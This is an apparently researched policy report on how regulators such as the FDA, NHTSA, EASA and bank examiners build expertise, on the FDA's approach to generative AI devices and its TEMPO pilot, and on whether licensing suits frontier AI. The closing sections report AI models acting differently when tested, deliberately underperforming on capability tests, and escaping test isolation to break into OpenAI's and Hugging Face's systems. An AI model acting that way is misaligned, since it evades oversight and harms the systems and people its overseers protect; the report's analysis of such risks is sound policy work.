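The device center's staffing since the dismissals is hard to measure because the center left its headcount out of its 2025 annual report and the FDA's parent department would not give MedTech Dive a figure. The FDA as a whole lost more than 4,400 people, about 21% of its workforce, between September 2024 and January 2026. The department said it was hiring more than 1,000 reviewers, inspectors and investigators across the FDA, but on 25 March 2026 the government's jobs site listed only 13 FDA vacancies. A former official estimated that a new reviewer needs two to three years of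 training, so reviewers hired in 2026 may not be fully trained until 2028 or 2029.

Some of the damage has been to the advice companies receive. One lawyer said that the FDA told his client how to analyse an AI product's performance, then changed its expectations a year later. Others described new reviewers reversing their predecessors' positions midway through an application, and letters that listed faults in too little detail for companies to fix them. These people work for applicants, so they are more likely to notice inconsistency and delay than a review that was too easy.

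The FDA authorized almost as many AI-enabled devices in the second quarter of 2026 as in the same quarter a year earlier. These figures don't show whether it has maintained its standards, because an overworked reviewer who asks fewer questions will clear products faster.

Part of the shortage is long-standing. A former official of the FDA's device laboratories, now at Canon's medical software business, told RAPS that the review divisions were generally understaffed during her time at the agency. GAO had also found that the FDA had trouble recruiting, training and keeping staff before 2025, and that most of the growth in its funding since 2008 had come from industry fees (GAO's *FDA* (2026)). Contracts like the one with ECRI let the FDA add capacity without hiring.

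### Bank examiners

Bank supervisors have better access to evidence than the FDA or NHTSA. An examiner can see the data behind a bank's model as well as its documentation, and can return the next year to check what has changed. The OCC and the Federal Reserve also employ economists and statisticians who help examine complicated models. There does not seem to be a public count of how many of them can assess a machine learning model.

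The Federal Reserve's supervision staff shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while the banking sector's assets grew by 37%, according to its review of Silicon Valley Bank. In October 2025 Bowman told staff that the Federal Reserve Board would cut its supervision division by about 30% by the end of 2026.

The OCC also depends on fees from the banks it supervises for its funding. If a national bank finds the OCC too strict, it can apply for a state charter, and the OCC would lose its fees. This is a reason to want evidence of how examiners treat models, though it doesn't prove that the OCC is lenient, and that evidence is confidential.

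### Test runs and joint studies

RDW did more of its own testing on FSD Supervised than the FDA normally does on a medical model. It used its own equipment and spent 3,000 hours on testing, about as many as two people work in a year. RDW issues about 50,000 type approvals a year, so it can give only a few products this much attention.

RDW also depended on Tesla for much of the data. According to RDW, its staff checked that the data was complete, accurate and verifiable, and its data experts rechecked the company's statistics. That work requires skill, but outsiders can't judge how well RDW did it. National authorities also face commercial pressure, because carmakers can choose which one to apply to and may avoid one with a reputation for being difficult.

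EASA had a harder problem because there was no accepted method for certifying a neural network when it started, so it ran joint projects with Daedalean. The FAA also studied the company's camera-based landing system. Both authorities learned from engineers who had built a working product.

EASA then paid for research by a wider group, made up of Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The project, described in EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*, ran from May 2022 to May 2024 and cost €1,457,400. At an assumed €150,000 a year per specialist, that would pay for about five specialists for two years. The contractors looked for ways to check whether training data is complete and representative, how well a model will perform on new data, and whether small changes in its input disrupt its output.

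The contractors tested the methods on three applications: transcribing air traffic control messages, avoiding collisions between drones, and inspecting aircraft from images. EASA wanted access to the software and development records as well as the final report. It says it assigned its own technical leads to each of the three research tasks and used the interim results in its next guidance. This is a good way for the regulator's staff to learn, because they can see where a method fails. But Airbus Protect belongs to Europe's largest aircraft maker, which will presumably want EASA to certify its own machine learning products. Publishing the final report and involving a public laboratory reduce this conflict of interest but don't remove it.

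The FAA lost about 2,000 of its 46,250 employees in 2025. Most FAA staff work on air traffic rather than certification, so these figures give little indication of how many employees can assess a neural network.

### Where expertise comes from

The regulators have used four ways of obtaining expertise:

| Source | Example | Strength | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring specialists | The FDA's AI reviewers | They learn from many companies' applications | They may hope for a better-paid job with an applicant |
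| Outside laboratories | LNE for EASA | Skills and equipment the regulator lacks | The laboratory may also want work from industry |
| Learning from applicants | EASA and the FAA with Daedalean | Early access to a real product and its engineers | The applicant can steer the rules towards its own design |
| The firm's own validators | US banks | They can see the code, the data and every version | The firm pays them and decides on their promotion |

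Hiring experts creates the least conflict of interest, but it is hard to sustain. FDA reviewers can usually earn more in industry, and one told MedTech Dive that several divisions had no team leaders left because they had all gone to work for companies.

Relying on a firm's own employees is a regulator's cheapest option and its riskiest. The FAA lets some employees of aircraft makers do certification work on its behalf. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld important information about a flight-control program from the FAA. The program did not use machine learning, but a firm could mislead a regulator about a model in the same way.

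A regulator that uses outside help still needs enough specialists of its own to notice when that help is wrong. RDW's recheck of Tesla's statistics is a good approach because it would take far fewer people than producing the statistics from scratch, and Tesla could not know in advance which calculations RDW would question.

### Skill, legal power or data

Regulators' lack of data and legal power explains more of the known failures than a lack of skill does. The FDA had reviewers who could have assessed Epic's first sepsis model, as they later did for the Sepsis ImmunoScore, but Epic's model reached hospitals without a review. Even with many more software engineers in August 2025, NHTSA might still not have seen Waymo's faulty school-bus update, because no rule required Waymo to show it to the agency.

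No analyst could have calculated the rate of injuries per operation in the TruDi case from the FDA's database. The FDA also can't require companies to follow its advice on how to carry out certain voluntary recalls, and GAO recommended that the FDA's parent department consider seeking that power. The Congressional Research Service notes that some people think the FDA's existing powers over AI devices are adequate, a view that is easier to defend for reviews before sale than for monitoring afterwards.

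Staffing and management matter more for delays than legal powers do. NHTSA has the power to demand Tesla's mileage figures and asked for them in 2024, so a lack of legal power does not explain why the Autopilot query is still open. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners had the skill to find the fault in the interest-rate model and the data to prove it, but they were slow to use their legal powers.

Poor judgement by reviewers is harder to detect from outside, so this record may understate it. If a reviewer overlooks a flaw in a test, the public sees only another clearance. The early change control plans for Caption Guidance may be an example, because they lacked the two user tests added in 2025. The reviewers in 2020 may have had good reasons to accept the plans without those tests, but the public documents do not give any.

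## How the FDA has handled generative AI

By September 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices, but it did not count any of them as generative AI. In June, the Congressional Research Service found no authorized generative device, and in September a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that there still wasn't one. As of early December, the FDA does not seem to have announced any.

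### Breakthrough designations and borderline cases

In March 2026 the FDA gave a breakthrough designation to RecovryAI's generative AI application for patients. Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners have designations for tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, and Modella AI has one for a tool that analyzes pathology images. The FDA refused Harrison.ai's petition for exemptions in April, but in November the company announced a breakthrough designation for software that drafts radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology Reporting*, 2026).

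A breakthrough designation gives a company more contact with reviewers and priority when it applies to sell a device, but does not permit the company to sell it. The FDA grants the designation if there is a reasonable expectation that the device could treat or diagnose a serious condition more effectively, a much lower standard than showing that it does. IDx-DR also had this designation, and the FDA still judged it on a trial of 900 patients.

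The count of zero generative devices depends on FDA's definition. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (FDA, 2024) defines a device as generative only if generative methods are "integral" to its output or functionality.

UpDoc, a voice agent that follows up with patients between visits, received 510(k) clearance on 23 December 2025. It uses a large language model to talk to the patient, but a fixed protocol underlies the conversation, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The FDA evidently doesn't count UpDoc as generative, presumably because of the protocol. Even a sound protocol could still give the wrong result if the language model misinterpreted a number the patient said.

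Image models are harder to classify. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Suppose a company adapts one to flag appendicitis on CT scans. A literal reading of the FDA's definition could cover this product if the foundation model is generative. But the FDA also describes generative models as generally meant to create new data, and a yes-or-no flag hardly fits that description. A reviewer can score the flag against a reference standard, as with other triage software. The agency does not seem to have published a rule for such cases, so its count of zero does not show that no authorized device contains a foundation model.

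### What is harder for a reviewer

The chest X-ray model in the earlier example takes one kind of image and returns one score, but a chatbot that advises people about symptoms must handle whatever they type. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient give more than a million combinations, even before differences in wording. In its 2024 paper, the FDA also expressed concern that it may be unable to classify a device by risk if nobody can define the limits of the device's intended use.

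Old test data is less useful for evaluating updates to a chatbot than updates to an X-ray model. A manufacturer can run a new version of an X-ray model on last year's images, but a new version of a chatbot may ask questions that patients in the stored conversations never answered. Giese (2026), in *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical...*, expects that major updates may therefore need new studies with people.

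A chatbot can also answer the same question differently on different runs. Suppose it answers 95 of 100 test questions safely. It might always fail the same five questions, or fail each question one time in 20. A single run gives about the same score in both cases. If the tester asks each question ten times, the chatbot fails five questions in the first case and about 40 at least once in the second. The maker could perhaps block the five bad topics in the first case, but it can't block all 100 in the second.

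Often there is no single correct answer to score against. Two good doctors may word their advice differently, ask for different tests or disagree about how urgent a symptom is. The tester needs a scoring guide and qualified people to apply it, and has to measure how often those people disagree.

Finally, the company that sells the device may not control the model inside it. The company may rent a language model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which can update or retire the model. The company also may not know what the training data contained, including whether the test questions were in it.

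### The advisory committee meetings

The FDA took these problems to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, in November 2024. The panel agreed that it may be important for patients and health professionals to know when they are using a generative AI device, MedTech Dive reported. Patient advocate Grace Cordovano cited a survey in which about 91% of patients wanted to be told if AI was used in decisions or communications about their care. She said patients had no idea where it was being used.

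Industry and doctors drew different conclusions from the meeting. AdvaMed, the device industry's main lobby group, argued that the FDA's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*).

The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told it that nearly a quarter of language model users in one study had used a model for mental health, and that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. General chatbots are mostly outside the FDA's authority because their makers don't offer them for a medical purpose. A company that openly builds a therapy device therefore faces more scrutiny than a company that makes a general chatbot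 people use for therapy.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not draft guidance and does not address whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

The paper rates each function of a device on two scales. One is how independently it acts:

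1. It gives information without steering the user, such as a heart risk score.
2. It gives information that directs the user towards an action.
3. It acts under a health professional's supervision.
4. It acts fully autonomously.

The other scale is how serious the consequences would be, from limited to severe, if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics recounts FDA examples in which advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low risk, but advice on whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department is high risk, although both only provide information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below autonomously starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke.

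The FDA would judge the output by its effect in practice, so a maker could not lower the software's risk rating by adding "talk to your doctor". Software for patients may get a higher risk rating than the same software for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The FDA would also treat excessive caution as a fault, because a chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency department never misses a heart attack but makes most of those visits unnecessary.

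These scales are sensible, but they give companies little to plan around. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not settle which functions are devices, how the ratings relate to the three existing risk classes, or how much evidence each rating would require. Formal guidance may also be years away, since the FDA took more than five years to turn its 2019 discussion paper on change control plans into final guidance.

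### Evidence before sale

Nobody can test every conversation a generative AI device might have, so the FDA proposes to assess them somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, who take exams and work under supervision without seeing every possible case. The maker would test the finished product, not just the foundation model inside it.

The paper lists ten elements for the exam stage, called benchmarking, and the maker would use those that suit the device. They include recognizing emergencies, staying within scope when a user tries to manipulate the device, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, giving consistent answers when the wording changes, and working equally well for people with different accents or levels of literacy. For devices that carry out multi-step tasks, another element covers whether they stop for human approval before doing something irreversible.

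The FDA would expect the maker to set its methods and acceptance criteria in advance. The agency notes that public benchmarks can be too easy for current models, unrepresentative of real patients, or already in the training data. Withholding the questions would help keep them out of the training data, but the FDA or another body would then have to keep writing new ones.

The FDA suggests five methods for the next step, which it calls clinical confirmation. The table lists the weaknesses that matter most for a chatbot.

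| Method | How it works | Main weakness for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes stored patient data | Stored patients can't answer its questions |
| Shadow deployment | It runs during real care, with its output hidden | It can't talk to the patient |
| Standardized patients | Trained actors play set cases | Actors may be clearer than sick people |
| Clinician adjudication | Independent clinicians judge its output on real cases | Clinicians disagree |
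| Prospective study | Patients or clinicians use it, sometimes in a randomized trial | It is slow and expensive |

Some devices would not need a prospective study. The FDA has also suggested comparing a device's open-ended answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with a "median clinician in practice". The second standard is lower than it sounds. If doctors make different mistakes, a patient's next doctor may catch the last one's error, but a chatbot as good as the median doctor could repeat one mistake with every patient who has the same symptoms.

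In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) sees benchmarking and clinical confirmation as largely new names for testing that device makers already do. She argues that the paper should first have addressed how a maker should write requirements for a product with such varied outputs. This is a serious gap because acceptance criteria normally come from those requirements, and a test can't pass or fail a product on a requirement like "gives good advice".

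### Monitoring and changes to the underlying model

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for more monitoring afterwards. The maker might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift.

Innolitics supports relying less on studies before sale and more on monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before sale tests only one version on one group of people and can bankrupt a company that has nothing to sell yet, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells help with this kind of work. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar trade-offs in older guidance but has been reluctant to make them in practice, and that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

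Her point about powers matters because the FDA's monitoring relies on reports that often never arrive. If the agency lets a chatbot onto the market on thinner evidence, it needs a way to make the company deliver the data afterward and to withdraw the product if the data are bad. An authorization that expires unless the company delivers the data would do this, though Congress might have to create it.

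Clinicians also cannot read all the conversations, so the FDA is open to letting language models do some of the judging, provided they are as independent as a human expert would have to be. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 conversations contain dangerous advice, and the judging model flags 90 of them along with 2% of the safe ones. Clinicians then have 288 conversations to read. But the model has passed the other ten dangerous ones, and a clinician who read a random 300 of the 9,712 conversations it passed would have about a 27% chance of finding any of them.

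One question in the paper is how device makers could detect and respond to a developer's updates to the underlying model, for example through contracts or technical controls. A maker could insist on advance notice and the right to keep using a fixed version until it has tested the new one. It could also rerun its benchmarks every night, which might catch an unannounced change. A predetermined change control plan could specify the tests that a replacement model must pass.

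The FDA also proposes a voluntary master file, in which the developer of a foundation model would confidentially describe the model's design, training data and known failures in health care, and promise to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications without seeing it. Drug regulation has a similar arrangement for capsule makers. But the FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and health care may be a small part of their business. Master files would be more useful if large device makers refused to buy models without them.

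### What the commenters wanted

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. Patients, health care providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech* (Reuter, 2026).

Groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This would protect doctors from blame, but the argument is sound for faults that doctors can't see, such as an unannounced change to the model. It is weaker for hospitals, because they hold the records that show how patients fared. The AMA, the largest American doctors' association, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation.

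Industry broadly likes the two scales. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) calls them "a meaningful conceptual advance" but asks the FDA to refine them and to exclude software that is not legally a device. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and foundation model developers, warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful products and discourage investment.

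Patient advocates are more worried about the products the FDA leaves out. Before the comment period closed, Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, even those not marketed for health. The discussion paper deals only with medical devices, so it does little for people who use them.

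Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. In the United States the states license doctors, so a federal test of a machine's clinical competence could blur the division between federal device regulation and state medical licensing.

### The TEMPO pilot

While it considers these questions, the FDA has let at least one generative AI therapist reach patients without authorization. It did so through a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), which began taking applications in January 2026. In the pilot, the FDA uses enforcement discretion to let selected companies offer a device while they collect data to apply for authorization later.

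TEMPO is tied to ACCESS, a Medicare program that makes regular payments for managing chronic conditions, and the exemption covers only care under ACCESS. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the maker must be based in the United States. The device must support outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises, and it must not pose a potentially serious risk to patients. The eligible conditions include high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic muscle and joint pain, depression and anxiety. The FDA plans to choose up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas.

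Before selecting a device, the FDA looks for evidence that it is adequately safe and can reasonably be expected to help. The agency also considers the company's plans for limiting risks, collecting data, setting performance goals and reporting problems, perhaps every six months. It expects the company to apply for ordinary authorization eventually.

A company can also ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics board review, which normally protect people who take part in research on a device. The FDA decides case by case. Its page *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* mentions waiving premarket authorization and the rules for investigational devices, but does not list any decisions on consent. Patients may still consent to treatment in the usual way. According to the same page, the FDA has not evaluated whether the device works for its use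 in the pilot.

Dexcom became the first participant on 22 July 2026. By 1 September there were four, according to Giese:

| Company | Product |
|---|---|
| Dexcom | A glucose-monitoring program with generative AI insights, which also helps screen for diabetes |
| Limbic | Therapy for depression from an AI voice agent |
| SonderMind | An app used alongside mental health treatment |
| Cadence | An algorithm that adjusts blood pressure medication |

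### Limbic's therapist

Limbic's product, Unpacked, gives scheduled 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy over ordinary phone calls, and patients can also call at any hour. Clinicians employed by a Limbic company review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over. The product is not for people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or eating disorders, or for frail patients over 80.

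Other models check each message from the patient for signs of danger, refer patients at risk to a person, and check each of the language model's replies before the patient hears it.

Limbic tested this design with 227 volunteers who had problems such as low mood or worry. Each had one session with a human therapist, a language model alone, or a language model with Limbic's checks. Twenty-two clinicians then graded the transcripts without knowing which was which, on a scale used to assess human therapists. The language models averaged 3.2 alone and 4.5 with the checks. About three-quarters of the sessions with checks scored high enough to rank in the top tenth of human sessions. Limbic tried four language models and got similar results from each once the checks were in place, which suggests that Limbic could replace the underlying model without much loss of quality.

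This is a better test than most radiology products have had. But it measured the apparent quality of a single session, not whether anyone's depression improved. The volunteers had not reported being at risk of harming themselves, and Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, may respond differently.

The danger check's published F1 score of 0.69 is also hard to interpret because it combines sensitivity, the share of dangerous messages caught, with the share of flags that are correct. A check that catches 69% of dangerous messages with 69% of its flags correct would get that score, and so would one that catches 95% with 54% correct. The first would be much worse for a patient who becomes suicidal during treatment. The FDA may have seen the separate numbers, and Limbic should publish them.

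### Is TEMPO a good trade?

The FDA and Medicare argue that TEMPO gives patients earlier access to useful technology and produces evidence from real care. An official quoted in the FDA's announcement of Dexcom's selection added that ACCESS rewards measurable improvements in health, so a company has a reason to care whether its product works. Some patients might otherwise get no therapy. The FDA also learns who uses the product and what happens to them, which it did not learn for Epic's first sepsis model.

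Critics, including Yesil Science in *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), object that patients get the product before it is proven safe. The exclusions and clinical supervision reduce the danger, and the limit on the number of companies keeps the experiment fairly small. It is harder to tell whether the data will show that the products work.

The FDA's public description of TEMPO does not require a comparison group, without which companies cannot tell how many patients recovered because of their product. Depression often improves without treatment, and people tend to seek help when they feel worst. Suppose 50 of 100 patients recover after three months with an AI therapist. The product helped ten of them if 40 would have recovered anyway, but none if all 50 would have. Companies could create a comparison group cheaply by choosing some patients at random to start a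 few months later and continue their usual care in the meantime.

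## Whether these methods would work for general-purpose AI

Limbic built its AI therapist to treat depression, so the FDA can ask whether patients' depression improves. A general-purpose language model can also write code, plan a holiday or look for security flaws, and its developer never listed most of the things people do with it. Proposals to approve such models in advance mostly concern frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time.

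### The proposals and the replies

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and take the license away from companies that broke safety standards. The same year, a group led by Markus Anderljung discussed requiring a government license to release frontier models widely, and possibly to develop them. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes both proposals.

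The main argument for requiring a license is that it gives the regulator bargaining power. A company that can't sell its product until an agency is satisfied has a strong reason to supply good evidence. AI Now Institute found that the FDA's ability to act drops significantly once a product is on the market. It also credits the FDA with creating knowledge, since drug companies had little reason to find out how their products worked until they needed evidence to sell them. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* adds that AI companies have already broken some of their voluntary commitments.

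Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, call licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation". Licensing could also protect the largest companies, which can most easily pay for the paperwork.

Other critics doubt that approval regulation suits general-purpose AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a government license depends on the results of required experiments. They argue that frontier models fit this poorly because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain and can spread, and many companies share the work of building and using a model. AI Now concludes that FDA-style review works best for particular applications, and that identifying every possible harm from an underlying model in advance may be intractable. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favorable to requiring approval for frontier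 models, but lists several steps governments should take first.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify. She wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence first. If she is right, an agency deciding whether to approve a frontier model today would have to either refuse it or accept evidence it couldn't properly judge.

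This is a serious objection to licensing now, but methods can improve. EASA developed learning assurance with Daedalean before it had any accepted way to certify a neural network. Their experience also suggests that progress can be slow, because PilotEye still seems to be uncertified five years after the application.

Congress has considered weaker measures than a license. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a company could challenge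 a block in federal court and that the negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

Under a licensing system such as the FDA's, the applicant must show that its device is safe enough. If the government instead had a power to block AI models, it would probably have to show that a model is dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized a leaked draft bill from Anthropic, partly because it seemed to set a very high bar for blocking a model. If the law demanded strong proof of a risk that nobody can yet measure well, the government could hardly ever use the power.

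### Intended use

Reviewers use a product's stated intended use to decide which evidence to ask for. This approach assumes that the maker can list the product's purposes and users, and that most people will keep to them. These assumptions don't hold for general-purpose assistants. A chemistry student and a would-be poisoner can type nearly the same question, and other companies use the model to build products its developer never considered. Even if the developer's terms of service forbid a use, people can still use the model that way.

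The FDA also relies on the intended use to determine which benefit to weigh against the risks. AI Now wants AI developers to prove both that their products are safe and that they work. This requirement is reasonable for software that reads scans, but for a general-purpose model the regulator would have to add up the benefits of thousands of unrelated uses.

A regulator could instead base requirements on what a model can do, as OpenAI does in its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the framework, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national rules based on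 capability.

Regulators can use capability thresholds to decide which models to examine, but the thresholds alone don't show how likely harm is, because that also depends on the safeguards, who has access and whether the model behaves as intended.

### Representative tests

An X-ray model's measured sensitivity is informative only if the test patients resemble future patients. Nobody can draw a similarly representative sample of future requests to a general-purpose assistant, partly because people find new uses whenever the model improves.

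Testers could find no failures in a large sample and still miss rare ones. Suppose an assistant has 100 million conversations a day, and testers find no catastrophic answers in a random 100,000. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is three per 100,000, which would still allow 3,000 catastrophic answers a day. The testers would need 300 million conversations with no catastrophic answers to bring the limit down to one a day.

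People who want to misuse the model also don't behave like a random sample. They keep changing their wording until something works.

Unlike an X-ray model, a language model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this "evaluation awareness" may be more common than the company believes. Car regulators have dealt with a similar problem. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, and tests on real roads helped expose the cheating. Regulators could compare an AI model's behavior in tests with records of its ordinary use, but someone would first have to spot the bad behavior in those records.

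To test how well a general-purpose model handles everyday tasks, a regulator could use competence exams like those the FDA is considering for medical chatbots, described in PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). To test whether the model can be misused, it could pay experts to attack it. Such an attack shows only whether those experts got past the model's safeguards in the time they had, so the regulator would need to specify the attackers' skills and hours as well as the required result.

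### A fixed version

Approval also assumes that people will use the version the regulator examined. A developer can easily keep a model's weights fixed, but an assistant's behavior also depends on the company's standing instructions, its safety filters, the tools it can use and how much randomness the developer allows in its word choice. The approved version would have to include all of these.

Commercial pressure makes it harder to keep one version of a general-purpose model for long. OpenAI reports that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. If a company finished a new version every month, two newer versions would be waiting for review by the end of a review as quick as the FDA's 89-day review of IDx-DR.

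A regulator could require an identification number for each combination of model, instructions and tools, as the UN rules do for software in cars. Investigators could then find out which version caused an incident. The regulator would still need a way to decide which changes to examine before release.

### A change plan for an assistant

For medical devices, that way is the predetermined change control plan. It assumes that the maker knows what a change is meant to alter and can test for the likely side effects. Suppose a company sells an assistant that answers questions, writes code, browses the web and can use customers' accounts. It wants permission to retrain the model every month without a new application. Its plan might include these clauses (all the numbers are invented):

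| Clause | Can a test settle it? |
|---|---|
| 1. The new version is at most two percentage points worse than the first approved version on 2,000 withheld office and coding tasks | Yes |
| 2. The assistant can't make a payment unless the user confirms it | Yes, if separate software blocks the payment |
| 3. The company can return all users to the previous version within an hour | Yes, with a drill |
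| 4. The assistant refuses to help anyone make a biological weapon | Only for the kinds of attack that testers try |
| 5. Retraining adds no dangerous ability missing from the plan | Only for abilities that somebody tests |
| 6. The assistant behaves as well when it has no sign of being watched as it does in tests | No accepted test exists |

Clause 1 works much like the Fibresolve test, with the first approved version as a fixed baseline. Suppose the first version solves 60 tasks that the new one fails, and the new version solves 50 that the first one fails. The new version is then half a percentage point worse, with a margin of error of about one point. The loss is probably no more than 1.5 points, so the update passes.

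Clause 2 is testable because it covers ordinary software around the model, which an inspector can read and try to bypass. It is still not a complete guarantee, since a capable model might find a flaw that the inspector missed.

For clause 4, suppose experts make 3,000 attempts to get help with a weapon and the assistant refuses every time. The upper limit on its failure rate is then one in 1,000 for attempts of that kind. At that rate, a person who made 1,000 separate attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone might also publish a new kind of attack the day after release. The clause could instead require a set number of expert hours without a success, along with monitoring and a limit on repeated attempts by one user.

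Clause 5 causes the most trouble for a change plan. Retraining a general-purpose model to write better code might well make it better at breaking into computers, whereas retraining an X-ray model on more X-rays doesn't teach it to write computer viruses. Testers can measure known dangerous abilities, but a low score doesn't prove that the ability is missing, because they may have given the model the wrong tools or it may have deliberately underperformed. The plan could instead require the company to apply again if the model's score on a fixed set of hacking tasks rose by more than five points. The EU uses numerical thresholds this way for changes to banks' capital models.

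Nobody can yet turn clause 6 into a test with a pass mark. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on safety benchmarks. The regulator would therefore have to limit what a misbehaving model could reach, much as Nasdaq's rule keeps its learned timer within a permitted range. This is much harder to do with an assistant, because people want it to read their email, run programs and use the web.

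A plan like this would help with routine quality and the controls around the model. But the clauses that tests can check cover few of the worst dangers, so a regulator that approved every update on clauses 1 to 3 alone would leave most of those dangers unchecked.

### Incident reports

Incident reporting works when someone notices the harm, connects it to the product and has a duty or reason to report it. If someone uses a general-purpose assistant to carry out a cyberattack, the victim may not know that AI was involved, and the attacker has good reason not to report it.

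AI developers could report incidents more informatively than device makers do. A company that runs a model on its own servers can count conversations and often search records of them, so it could report usage along with incidents. The FDA's and NHTSA's databases lack usage figures. Privacy limits how much of the records staff can read, and the developer gets no records from people who run the model on their own computers.

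Companies still have a lot of discretion over what they disclose. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI employees can flag incidents for possible publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. The outlet also reported that California sued OpenAI on 18 November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents allegedly escaped from testing environments.

A legal duty to report incidents should use triggers that don't depend on the company's opinion of the harm, as NHTSA's crash order does. The triggers could include any unauthorized access to an outside system and any case where a model disabled its own monitoring. Companies should also report the number of agent runs, so that outsiders can calculate an incident rate.

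### Recall

For a recall to work, the maker must be able to reach every copy and have something better to replace it with. A developer can reach a model on its own servers more easily than a carmaker can reach its cars. Tesla's Autopilot fix took months to reach most cars, while an AI company can switch all its users to an older model in hours. A sudden withdrawal could still hurt customers who rely on the model, such as hospitals, so they need notice or a safe replacement where possible.

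A House bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order would be the closest thing to a recall order, as long as the company still controlled the model.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safety training and run the model on private computers. A regulator cannot recall those copies. It could require stricter tests before publication and a period in which the model is available only on the developer's servers, but attackers may still discover a dangerous use after the weights are public. However, published weights also let outside researchers examine a model and let small companies avoid depending on a few large ones. The extra review should therefore apply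 only to models capable enough that a mistaken decision to publish them would do serious harm.

### Harm before release

Some of the most serious incidents so far involved models that were not for sale. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

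eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning in August while it strengthened its safeguards. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access.

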